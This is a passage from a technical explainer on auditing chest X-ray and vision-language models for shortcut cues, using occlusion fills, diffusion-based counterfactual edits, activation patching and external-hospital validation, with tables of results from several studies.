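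| Inpainting by a generative network | Can look realistic | May redraw the disease, or add a feature that was never there |

Rong and colleagues compared filling hidden pixels with a single colour and filling them by interpolation. Their interpolation method sets each hidden pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. A second network could identify which pixels were hidden almost perfectly with the single colour, but much less accurately with interpolation.

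They then used the two fills to rank eight attribution methods, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. With a single colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, so the order of removal determined which method looked best. With interpolation, the correlation was 0.61. Interpolation also made rankings with and without retraining agree much better, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 instead of 0.15 and 0.09. A less conspicuous fill therefore removed much of the disagreement between rankings, at least for small everyday photographs.

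There is no standard way to fill the occluded region. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, considers blurring and inpainting good candidates and warns that filling the region with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) prefers blurring and inpainting to black masks. It also recommends repeating the test with several mask sizes, since large masks can remove several features at once and small ones give unstable results.

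Using two fills with different weaknesses is a sensible precaution. If a model still detects effusion after the auditor fills the region with black and then with inpainted healthy lung, neither the strange look of the black mask nor a faint remnant of the fluid is likely to explain the result. If the two results differ, the auditor has learned more about the fills than about the model. Inpainting also changes what the test measures, because the model receives a plausible image of a different chest and its answer depends on what the generator drew in the hidden region.

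## Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit makes a realistic change to one feature of an image, such as a side marker or a chest drain, and keeps the rest as it was. A mask removes everything in an area and leaves a hole that no real X-ray contains. If the model's answer changes after a counterfactual edit, that feature was decisive, provided the edit changed nothing else, which is the hardest part to ensure.

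### Cutting, pasting and filling in

The simplest edit is cut and paste. To test the invented hospital's pneumonia model, an auditor could copy a radiopaque letter from one X-ray and paste it over the digital letter on another. Every pixel outside the patch stays the same, so a changed answer can't be due to the lungs. It could be due to the edge of the patch, so the auditor also makes a control edit by pasting a different digital letter over the original. This leaves the same kind of edge in the same place without changing the type of letter. The text swaps in the COVID-19 audit and the scale bars added to mole photographs were also cut-and-paste edits.

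Pasting works well on a plain background, but a chest drain crosses ribs and lung, and the image doesn't show the tissue behind it. The auditor can instead outline such an object and have a generative network inpaint it. A drain's outline is narrow, so the network generates much less anatomy than it would for a box over the lungs. However, the network may draw the drain again. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that an inpainting step with no instruction about the feature can undo the edit.

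### How a diffusion model makes a masked edit

Most recent editors are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise remains. At step *t*, the noisy image is *x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*, where *x*₀ is the original, *ε* is the noise and *a*ₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A network learns to estimate *ε* from the noisy image, often guided by a text description. To create a new image, the software starts with pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time.

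An editor starts with a real image. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, use two outlines, an edit mask around what should change and a keep mask around what must stay. Their method, also called RadEdit, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the original X-ray and save a noisy copy for every step.
2. Start from the noisiest copy. Estimate its noise once with a prompt, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process" (a radiologist's phrase for a normal X-ray), and once without.
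3. Inside the edit mask, exaggerate the effect of the prompt by using *ε*₀ + 15(*ε*₁ − *ε*₀), where *ε*₁ is the estimate with the prompt and *ε*₀ the estimate without it. Elsewhere, use *ε*₀.
4. Remove one step's worth of noise.
5. Inside the keep mask, put back the saved copy of the original for that step.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains.

Areas in neither mask can change slightly so that the generator can blend the edit into its surroundings. The software works on a compressed version of the X-ray, in which each cell represents 8 by 8 pixels, so protected areas may also change slightly when it restores the full image. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) finish by pasting the original pixels back outside the edited area. In regions that should not have changed, this reduced the average error from 0.0190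 to 0.0075 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

### Removing the disease and keeping the cue

Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit to create X-rays of a kind that is rare in real datasets. For one test, they removed the signs of COVID-19 and left everything outside the boxes around the disease unchanged, including the side markers. For another, they removed the pneumothorax but kept the chest drain. Their real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, and editing produced more than 600.

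They ran two models on each set. One was trained on data in which the cue predicted the disease. The comparison model had better training. For COVID-19, it was trained on X-rays with and without the disease that came from the same source. For pneumothorax, it was trained on a different dataset that included outlines of the disease and the drains.

| Task | Model | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
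|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Trained on biased data | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Comparison | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | Trained on biased data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Comparison | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The biased model's accuracy of 5.5% means that it still predicted COVID-19 in 94.5% of the edited images, none of which should show the disease. If bad edits had left some of the disease behind, the comparison model should have failed too, but its accuracy was 76.0%, close to its accuracy on real images. The comparison with real images is needed because a model that always outputs No would score 100% on the edited ones. The pneumothorax comparison model's accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, which could reflect some remaining reliance on drains or some faulty edits.

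RadEdit also exposed a weakness in the networks that auditors use to outline lungs. Pérez-García and colleagues used it to add consolidation, in which fluid or cells fill the lung's air spaces, to healthy X-rays. The Dice score fell from 0.974 to 0.859 for a network trained mostly on healthy lungs and from 0.955 to 0.881 for one trained on more varied lungs, so more varied training data reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

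### Removing and adding the cue

Weng and colleagues edited the cue without changing the disease. Their method, FastDiME, needs images labelled for the presence of the cue, but not outlines of it. For example, a classifier trained to recognise pacemakers guides a diffusion model towards an image without one. Partway through, the software starts comparing the edited image with the original, marks where they differ most and restores everything else. FastDiME took 46 minutes to edit 1,000 small photographs of faces, compared with more than 12 hours for the method on which it is based.

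To check that the edits could measure reliance on a cue, the researchers trained disease classifiers on datasets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased patients had the cue. At 50%, the cue was uninformative. They then removed the cue from test images that had it and added it to those that did not.

| Cue and disease | Diseased training images with the cue | Average size of change in score | Average effect of removing the cue | Average effect of adding the cue |
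|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 50% | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 100% | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 50% | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Ruler, malignant mole | 100% | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Ruler, malignant mole | 50% | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The effects were much larger for the biased classifiers, as expected. The drain results also show why auditors should test both adding and removing a feature. Removing drains lowered the biased classifier's score by only 0.04, while adding them raised it by 0.22, so an auditor who only removed drains might have missed the classifier's reliance on them. Removal may have had little effect because the edits left traces of the drains or because other evidence kept the scores high.

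The pacemaker edits changed the balanced classifier's scores by an average of 0.12 in either direction, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Some of this change probably comes from the editing itself. An auditor who reports only the size of the changes therefore needs a control to tell how much the cue caused.

Edits can also test cues that no mask can isolate. An X-ray's projection, such as anteroposterior (AP) or posteroanterior (PA), affects the whole image, including the apparent size of the heart and the position of the shoulder blades. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained effusion classifiers at ten levels of correlation between projection and disease, then used a generator to convert AP views to PA and PA views to AP.

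The switch changed 11% of the answers when the two were unrelated and 47% when they were most strongly correlated. The AUC on real images, which had the same bias as the training data, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and would not have revealed the problem. As a control, the images were mirrored, shifted slightly or changed in brightness, and the effect of these changes was about the same at all ten correlation levels. The edits may have disturbed the effusion in some images, which could explain part of the 11%. This is unlikely to explain the rise to 47%, because the same generator made the edits at every level.

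### Adding a disease to a normal X-ray

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a disease to an X-ray that has none. If the auditor adds fluid around the lung and the audited model's score for a hernia rises, the model may be treating one disease as evidence of another. The editor combines RoentGen, a diffusion model trained on chest X-rays and their reports from a Boston hospital, with the procedure of a general-purpose image editor, and it required no further training. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the X-ray, then removes the noise under a prompt that names the disease. It uses no masks and takes less than two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

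The researchers chose 100 normal X-rays and made eight edits of each. Two readers judged 400 edits each without knowing the prompts. They were a resident and a board-certified radiologist according to the paper's results section, but both were board-certified according to its methods section. The readers found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the edits for six conditions: enlarged heart, edema, effusion, pneumonia, hernia and lung mass. The rates for emphysema and lung nodules were 76% and 70%, so the researchers dropped both from the later experiments.

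The readers accepted 93% of the edits as realistic, and 97% in a second study that mixed edits with real X-rays. These figures may be too high, because in the main study an edit counted as unrealistic only if a reader said so in an optional comment. The edits also added diseases nobody had requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the edits for edema, which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes both, but it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the edits for each of the other conditions.

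Cooke and colleagues then tested four publicly available models. They converted each score into a percentile of the model's scores for the whole dataset and recorded the median change after each edit. All four models changed their scores for diseases that had not been added:

- **TorchXRayVision (All)**, trained on several datasets, raised its scores for every disease after the addition of a mass, effusion, edema or an enlarged heart.
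- **TorchXRayVision (NIH)**, trained only on ChestX-ray14, showed less of this effect.
- **ELIXR-B**, a foundation model (a large model meant to be adapted to many tasks), reacted strongly for all the diseases. Its scores for pneumonia and edema rose most, by 58 to 75 percentile points.
- **Ark+**, another foundation model, was the least affected overall, but adding a mass raised its scores for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 points.

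Some of these increases may be correct. If an edit meant to add effusion also enlarges the heart, the score for an enlarged heart should rise. The researchers excluded edits that readers had marked as unrealistic or as containing a disease outside the eight they studied, but kept edits that contained one of the eight that hadn't been requested. The rises in the hernia score are harder to explain this way.

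The generator may also change the image in ways unrelated to the disease it adds. Both foundation models tended to report edema whichever disease the researchers had added. The models could be treating any illness as a sign of edema, or every edit could be making the lungs slightly hazy. A neutral edit, which passes the X-ray through the generator without adding a disease, would help separate these explanations, but the study compared the edited images only with untouched originals.

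The researchers also tried to correct the problem by training a new model on 65,315 real X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and 136,000 synthetic ones. They compared it with TorchXRayVision (NIH), which was trained only on real X-rays. The table gives both models' AUCs on ChestX-ray14 and on PadChest, the Spanish collection, which neither model was trained on.

| Disease | ChestX-ray14, real only | ChestX-ray14, with edits | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with edits | PadChest, Ark+ |
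|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.927 |
| Edema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 | 0.869 |
| Effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 | 0.939 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 | 0.877 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 | 0.862 |
| Mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.932 |

The gains on PadChest were small except for hernia, and Ark+, which was trained on far more data, was better at every other condition. Some of the new model's improvement may have come from indirect access to extra data rather than from losing its shortcuts, because RoentGen, which made the synthetic images, was trained on another hospital's X-rays.

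In the same stress test, the new model raised its scores for other diseases much less. It still overestimated pneumonia when the edit added a mass, and an enlarged heart when the edit added edema. Each edit was meant to add exactly one disease, and the model had also developed a tendency to underestimate a disease when another was present. This could be dangerous for hospital patients, who often have several diseases.

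### How a generator carries over its bias

A generator learns which features occur together, whether or not one causes the other. An X-ray without a pneumothorax usually has no chest drain, so a generator prompted to remove the pneumothorax may remove the drain too. Pérez-García and colleagues saw this when they edited without masks. In the COVID-19 images, the unmasked edits also deleted side markers. An editor that generated its own mask for the pneumothorax did little better, because its masks often included the drain.

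An edit that changes more than intended can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut or falsely suggest it. Suppose a model detects pneumothorax entirely from the chest drain. If an edit meant to remove only the pneumothorax also removes the drain, the score falls and the model appears to rely on the pneumothorax. If an edit meant to add only a drain also adds a pocket of air, the score of a model that ignores drains rises, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the model relies on them.

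*Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, 2026) measured these side effects by gradually adding effusion to X-rays and using a classifier to track 14 other findings. The probability of a typical finding drifted by 0.46, and the findings most closely associated with effusion tended to drift most. Penalising changes in the other findings reduced the drift to 0.20 and hardly affected the progress of the effusion. The same classifier both guided the edits and measured the drift, so the improvement may be partly specific to that classifier. But when two radiology trainees ranked the images by severity, their rankings also matched the intended order better with the penalty (a rank correlation of 0.61) than without it (0.47).

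A keep mask prevents some of these errors, but only if the cue and the disease are in different parts of the image. When they overlap, the generator needs better training. Weng and colleagues trained the classifier that steers their medical edits only on images from patients with the disease, so that it could not use the disease to recognise the cue.

Developers who retrain a model on edits should audit it with a different generator, as Xing and colleagues did, because the model may otherwise pass by learning patterns specific to the first generator's edits. When projection and effusion were most strongly correlated, retraining on edits reduced the share of answers that changed with the projection from 59% to 12%, as measured with the separate generator.

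Bias in the generator matters less for retraining than for auditing. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) trained generators on data with a planted correlation between disease and sex, then used their images to rebalance a classifier's training set. The classifier improved on unbiased test data at every level of bias. Extra training images can help on average even if many are flawed, but an audit attributes each changed answer to a particular feature, and a flawed image can make that attribution wrong.

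### The checks an edit must pass

Auditors should check the edits before running the model under audit, so that its answers can't influence which edits they keep.

A classifier can check whether thousands of edits changed the intended feature, but the result depends on the classifier. When Xing and colleagues had six public classifiers judge the same attempts to add or remove effusion, the apparent success rate ranged from 32% to 47%. Clinicians therefore need to read a sample of the edits, even when software checks the rest.

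To check that nothing else changed, the auditor should outline the comparison areas independently of the edit mask. If the editor pastes back the original pixels outside its mask, comparing those pixels will show no error even when the mask covers the wrong place. Counting objects also helps. Afaq and Raza found that their editor preserved the medical devices in 476 of 480 cases.

Each edit has to pass every check. Afaq and Raza compared their own editor with RadEdit in a blinded reading. Of the 240 RadEdit images, 92.1% had the requested change, 7.1% had an unwanted one and 97.1% were of acceptable quality, but only 82.1% passed all three checks. If a model changes its answer on 10% of such edits, the 17.9% that are faulty could account for all of those changes.

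**A control edit of equal size has little effect.** For a pasted letter, the control is another letter of the same type. For a diffusion edit, it can be a neutral edit with the same mask and amount of noise. This check catches traces of the generator that people can't see.

**A clinician's reading should change only when an edit alters the medical evidence.** Removing a pneumothorax should change the diagnosis, but removing a side marker should not. The clinician should read originals and edits in random order without knowing which is which. If the reading changes after a marker edit, either the edit altered the medical evidence or the reading varied by chance. Repeat readings of unedited images can measure that chance variation.

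### From paired scores to an effect

Suppose an auditor has X-rays from eight patients at the invented hospital, all with digital letters. The auditor edits each X-ray in two ways, pasting in another digital letter for the control edit and a radiopaque letter for the marker edit. The last column is the control score minus the marker-edit score, so it measures the effect of the marker beyond that of pasting.

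| Patient | Original | Control edit | Marker edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The digital letter raises the model's probability of pneumonia by 0.225 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.130 across the eight patients. The standard error is 0.130/√8 = 0.046. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.12 to 0.33, so an effect of zero is hard to reconcile with the data.

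If the auditor ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of edits as coming from different patients, the interval would run from 0.02 to 0.43, because patients differ so much in their overall scores.

With a threshold of 0.5, the marker edit changes four of the eight answers and the control edit changes one. Patient 5's answer changes after a drop of only 0.06, while patient 1's stays the same after a drop of 0.28, so the auditor should report the change in scores beside these counts.

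If some patients have several X-rays, the formula gives too narrow an interval, because images of the same person tend to give similar results. A bootstrap that resamples patients fixes this. The software draws as many patients as there are in the study, allowing repeats, keeps all the images of each and calculates the mean difference. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Afaq and Raza used 5,000 repetitions to compare two editors on 2,400 edits from 1,200 patients. Neither kind of interval accounts for faulty edits. If the edits also clear the lungs, adding patients makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct that error.

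### Cues that nobody edits

Counterfactual edits test only the cues an auditor thinks to edit, such as letters, drains and rulers. Pérez-García and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, since someone must study the data and the model to predict a failure before simulating it.

An auditor can sometimes find a new cue by asking a generator for any realistic change that reverses the model's answer, as in the COVID-19 audit, and then testing each visible change with a narrower edit. But this search can only find features the generator can draw. RoentGen, for example, was trained on one hospital's X-rays and may be unable to reproduce another hospital's markers or equipment.

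Faint scanner noise is especially difficult to edit. Many diffusion editors compress the image first, and Xing and colleagues note that their generator can't recover detail lost in compression. If that detail includes noise that a model relies on, every edit will remove it. A neutral edit that changes many answers may therefore be the only sign that the model relies on such noise, although it could equally mean that the model is sensitive to traces left by the generator.

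## Causal patching inside the model

Causal patching, also called activation patching or causal tracing, changes activations inside the model, whereas occlusion tests and counterfactual edits change the image. The auditor copies an activation, such as the vector for one image token at one layer, from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. If editing a side marker changes the answer, patching can trace how information about the marker reaches the output. Some researchers also use patching to find which parts of an image matter without choosing a cue in advance.

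### Three runs and a recovery score

In the clean run, the model receives the original image and the software saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model receives an altered image that gives a different score. The patched run uses the altered image again, but the software overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The recovery score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

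where each term is the model's score for the same answer. A recovery of 0 means that the copied activation made no difference, and 1 means that it restored the clean score completely.

Suppose the invented hospital's pneumonia model is a VLM. Its score for "pneumonia" is 2 on an X-ray with a digital letter and −3 after the auditor pastes in a radiopaque letter, which leaves a gap of 5 to recover. The auditor then copies four activations, one at a time.

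| Activation copied from the clean run | Patched score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Token over the marker, layer 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Token over the lung, layer 2 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Token over the marker, layer 20 | −2.5 | 0.1 |
| Last token of the question, layer 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

At layer 2, the information about the letter is still in the marker's own token. By layer 20, most of what affects the answer has moved to the last token of the question, where the model starts writing its answer.

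Recoveries don't have to add up to 1, and a single recovery can be below 0 or above 1. For example, a patched score of 2.5 would give a recovery of 1.1. Recovery is also unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. If they were 2.0 and 1.9, a stray increase of 0.1 in the patched score would count as full recovery.

A high recovery shows that an activation is enough to restore the score, but not that the model needs it. To test whether it does, the auditor removes the activation from the clean run. As with redundant cues in an image, removing one activation may not change the score if another carries the same information.

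### From image tokens to image regions

Each image token in a vision transformer starts from one patch of the image, so the auditor can measure how much of that patch lies in the relevant region. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image divided into 14-pixel patches gives a 16 by 16 grid, or 256 tokens.

A common measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical shapes, but a patch is usually much smaller than the region. If the region is a box of 4 by 5 patches, a patch wholly inside it has an IoU of only 1/20, or 0.05, and a patch half inside it has an IoU of 0.5/20.5, or 0.024. The share of the patch that lies inside the region, here 100% and 50%, is easier to interpret.

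### Causal tokens outside the target

In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) tested whether the tokens with the largest effects lie on the relevant object. They started with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. Each photograph came with a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt" and a box around the object it described. The researchers added random noise to the photograph, then restored a single token at a single layer each time and calculated how much of the matching score returned.

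Over 100 samples, the correlation between a token's recovery and its IoU with the box was 0.062. It was low at every layer and rose slightly in the later ones. In one example, a single token recovered 0.718 of the score although its IoU with the box was 0.049. Several other highly ranked tokens didn't overlap the box at all.

The researchers then repeated the test on six larger VLMs, with blur and the kind of noise found in diffusion models. The table gives the correlation and the average recovery of the most influential token.

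| Model | Correlation, noise | Correlation, blur | Top recovery, noise | Top recovery, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| InternVL | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SmolVLM | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.17 | −0.49 |

The results for SmolVLM come from one run, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from them. They ran InternVL six times and the others ten times for each corruption. Most of the models had some tokens with large effects, so a lack of influential tokens doesn't explain the low correlations. S and colleagues conclude that a token can be causally important even if it lies outside the region the query requires.

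The numbers support this less firmly than they seem to. The researchers present the token with an IoU of 0.049 as having little overlap with the target, but a token wholly inside a box of about 20 patches would have the same IoU. Only the tokens with zero overlap certainly lie outside the target.

A low correlation is also hard to interpret when few tokens matter. Suppose an image has 256 tokens, 20 of them in the box, and only one token affects the score. The correlation is only 0.22 if that token is inside the box, even though the model then relies entirely on the target, and −0.02 if it is outside. An average of 0.062 would then mean that the influential token was inside the box in about a third of images, compared with 8% by chance. This is only an illustration, since more tokens affect the score in real models, but it shows that a correlation of 0.062 doesn't mean the location is irrelevant.

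A further problem is that noise over the whole photograph damages both the target and everything else. Restoring a background token may then raise the score by making the image look more like an ordinary photograph, even if the model does not use the background to recognise the object.

### What a token holds after several layers

A token whose patch lies entirely outside the target may still carry evidence from inside it, because attention in each layer can add information from other tokens. The token for a patch of shoulder initially describes only the shoulder, but several layers later it may also contain information about fluid at the base of the lung. Copying it could then restore the answer "effusion" even if the model does not use the shoulder. The opposite error is also possible, because a token over the lung may contain information about the side marker.

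The results for each layer are only weak evidence against mixing as the whole explanation. If it were, recovery should match location well in the first layers and less well later, but the correlation was low from the start and rose slightly towards the end. However, when the whole image is noisy, restoring one patch among hundreds may barely change the score, and the early correlation will then be close to zero whatever the model uses. S and colleagues suggest that the models rely on information distributed across the image, which is compatible with both mixing and real use of the background.

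An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by controlling what differs between the clean and corrupted runs. Suppose patching the shoulder token recovers 0.6 of the score when the two X-rays differ only in the lung, and 0.02 when they differ only in the marker. The token then carries evidence from the lung, even though its patch is over the shoulder.

### V-SEAM's edits

*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) made local changes of this kind to everyday photographs, using 12,647 yes-or-no questions and two VLMs, LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP. Each edit changed an object, one of its attributes or its relation to another object.

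| What changes | Original question | What the edited image should show |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Is the chair made of wood? | A metal chair |
| Object | Is there a chair in this picture? | A table instead |
| Relation | Is the person riding the horse? | The person feeding the horse |

A language model, GPT-4o, rewrote each question to describe the change. One program then outlined the area to change, and another redrew it. The researchers inspected the edits and discarded about 10% because the change had failed or spread to other parts of the image. They kept only cases in which the model answered correctly before the edit and differently after it, which also avoids pairs of runs whose outputs barely differ.

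Wang and colleagues measured the disturbance by comparing CLIP's features for the original and altered images. On questions about colour, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical features, was 0.92 for their edits, 0.60 for masks and 0.69 when a diffusion model redrew the whole image. Light noise reached 0.88, so high similarity doesn't prove that an edit changed the right thing. The visual inspection is better evidence for that.

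Patching showed that the models drew on the image tokens first, combined them with the question in the middle layers and depended mostly on the question's tokens after about layer 15. The researchers also tested attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens, by replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. A head counted as helpful if this made a correct answer less likely, and as harmful if it made the correct answer more likely on questions the model had got wrong.

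On questions about animals and actions, the ten most helpful heads directed 79% to 87% of their attention to the object's box, while the ten most harmful directed 7% to 16% there. The most helpful heads therefore took their information from the object's tokens. This doesn't contradict the low correlations in *Where To Look?*, which concern single tokens after noise was added to the whole image. The mixing objection also applies here, because a token inside the box can hold information from outside it.

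Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5%, but this was measured on the same questions used to choose the heads. On a separate benchmark, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points.

### When the image and the text disagree

A VLM can also ignore the relevant region because the words point to a different answer. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied this with pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. Across ten VLMs, the usual colour ("yellow") outscored the visible one in 4% to 42% of cases.

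The models still encoded the visible colour. A simple classifier could identify it from the activations a tenth of the way through each model with an AUC above 0.86, and it did almost equally well whether the model's answer was right or wrong. When the models answered wrongly, an association learned in training had overridden this information.

For nine of the models, the researchers then copied activations from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one, using 100 pictures per model.

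| Tokens replaced at the chosen layer | Answers that switched to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

In the first row, the answer should follow the yellow-banana run whichever layer the researchers choose, because replacing every token at a layer gives all later layers the same numbers as in that run. The comparison between image and text tokens is more informative, and shows that the colour information was mostly still in the image tokens.

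In one model, Qwen2-VL, replacing all tokens switched 82% of the answers, while replacing only the image tokens switched 57%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues infer that some visual information had moved into the text positions. Replacing only the text tokens switched none of the answers, so the information in them was not enough to change an answer, though it may have helped preserve the original one. This is indirect evidence that a token's position doesn't reveal where its information came from. But it concerns the language model, and neither this study nor *Where To Look?* measured mixing inside the image encoder.

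The last token can still matter despite that result. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) kept the same picture of a blue strawberry and changed the question from what colour "this strawberry here" is to what colour a strawberry "usually" is. Copying a single head's output at the last token switched up to 74% of the answers from the usual colour to the visible one. The decision formed in the second half of the network, so an auditor who patches the last token at an earlier layer may find nothing because the information has not arrived yet. This study also changed the question, whereas the other changed the image.

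Lietzow and colleagues then removed the heads that promoted the switch, fewer than 5% of the total. This changed between 68% and 96% of the answers about the usual colour but at most 7.5% of those about the visible colour. In these models, reporting what the image showed was the default, and answering from general knowledge depended on a small set of heads.

In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied patching to medical questions in both medical and general VLMs. They studied two failures. In one, the model's answer follows a misleading sentence that contradicts the image. In the other, the model gives a definite answer even though a black mask hides the part of the image needed for the diagnosis.

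For the misleading sentences, the clean run used the same image with text that did not conflict with the image. The two prompts could differ in length, so the researchers patched only eight tokens around the answer. This identified a broad band of middle layers. They then turned off individual heads in that band and selected those for which this reduced the failure without much effect on ordinary answers.

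When the misleading sentence came just before the question, the medical model Hulu-Med 4B followed it in 44.6% of radiology questions. Silencing six selected heads reduced this rate to 14.4%, while silencing six random heads reduced it to 40.8%. Silencing the selected heads worked less well when the sentence came immediately before the answer, reducing the rate from 98.2% to 70.3%.

The test on masked images is closer to an audit for outside evidence. With the relevant region hidden, Hulu-Med 4B answered "unknown" for 38% of images and still gave a definite answer for the other 62%. Silencing six heads raised the share of "unknown" answers to 65%. Accuracy on whole images started at 100% because the researchers had selected images that the model originally got right. Silencing the heads lowered it to 90.7%, which would be a considerable loss for a doctor.

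Zhu and colleagues treat a definite answer to a masked image as a failure to abstain, and their method makes the model abstain more often. They didn't test what the 62% of answers were based on. The model may have used a cue outside the mask, the wording of the question or a default answer. Telling these apart would require the control masks, blank images and text-only controls used in occlusion tests.

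### Access, cost and clinical use

Patching requires software that can read and overwrite a model's activations during a run. Lietzow and colleagues used NNsight for this, on models whose weights anyone can download. An outside auditor can't patch a commercial product that accepts an image and returns only an answer, so the manufacturer would have to run the tests or give the auditor access to the model's internals.

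Patching also takes many runs. A model with 36 layers and 256 image tokens has 9,216 combinations of layer and token, so testing each one on 100 images takes almost a million runs. Wang and colleagues say this computation makes their method harder to apply to larger models and datasets. A staged search takes fewer runs. Zhu and colleagues first narrowed down the layers and then tested heads, which took 227 to 346 runs per example. For Hulu-Med 4B, the total was 111,342 runs, or about six hours at the 0.2 seconds the paper reports for an ordinary run.

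Some patching runs should be controls. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, patched LLaVA-1.5 when it agreed with plainly false statements about an image, which corrected about 23% of the answers. One control copied a run's activations back into the same run, where any change in the output would indicate a software error. Another used activations from a random, unrelated example to test whether any foreign activations would have the same effect. The paper's account of where the effect lies is less reliable, because it credits LLaVA's cross-attention layers, while Wang and colleagues class LLaVA among the models that connect image and text by a different mechanism.

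None of these six studies used patching to catch a clinical shortcut before a model was deployed. Five used everyday images, and *CRAFT* tested misleading text and hidden regions, not side markers, drains or scanners. A convincing first test would be to train a medical VLM on X-rays with a planted cue and check whether patching traces the answer back to that cue.

Such a test would still need pairs of images that differ only in the cue, so any faults in the edits would affect its results. For a cue like the photoacoustic machines' fingerprints, which nobody can draw or erase by hand, the auditor would need images of the same patients from two machines.

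## Testing at outside hospitals

External-site validation means testing a model on images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The auditor needs reliable diagnoses for these images, but doesn't need outlines of the relevant region, a suspected cue or access to the model's internals. The test can expose reliance on cues that nobody can mask or edit, such as scanner noise, because another hospital usually has different scanners.

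### What a fall in performance can mean

A shortcut that comes from one hospital's routine, such as the digital letters in the invented example, should fail at other hospitals. A model that scores well at the hospital that supplied its training data and badly elsewhere may therefore have learned such a shortcut. But a model without shortcuts can also do worse at a new hospital, for several reasons.

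Differences in disease rate between hospitals can change how often a model's positive answers are correct, even if the model itself is unchanged. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% everywhere. At a hospital where 34% of patients have pneumonia, 82% of its positive answers are correct, compared with only 8% at a hospital where 1% of patients have it. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend directly on the disease rate, so they are safer for comparing hospitals.

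AUC depends on the patients and the labels. Early pneumonia is harder to see than advanced pneumonia, so the AUC will be lower at a hospital that sees milder cases. It will also be lower at a hospital whose patients often have other diseases that look similar. If one hospital records "possible pneumonia" as a positive case and another doesn't, the model is tested against two different definitions of pneumonia.

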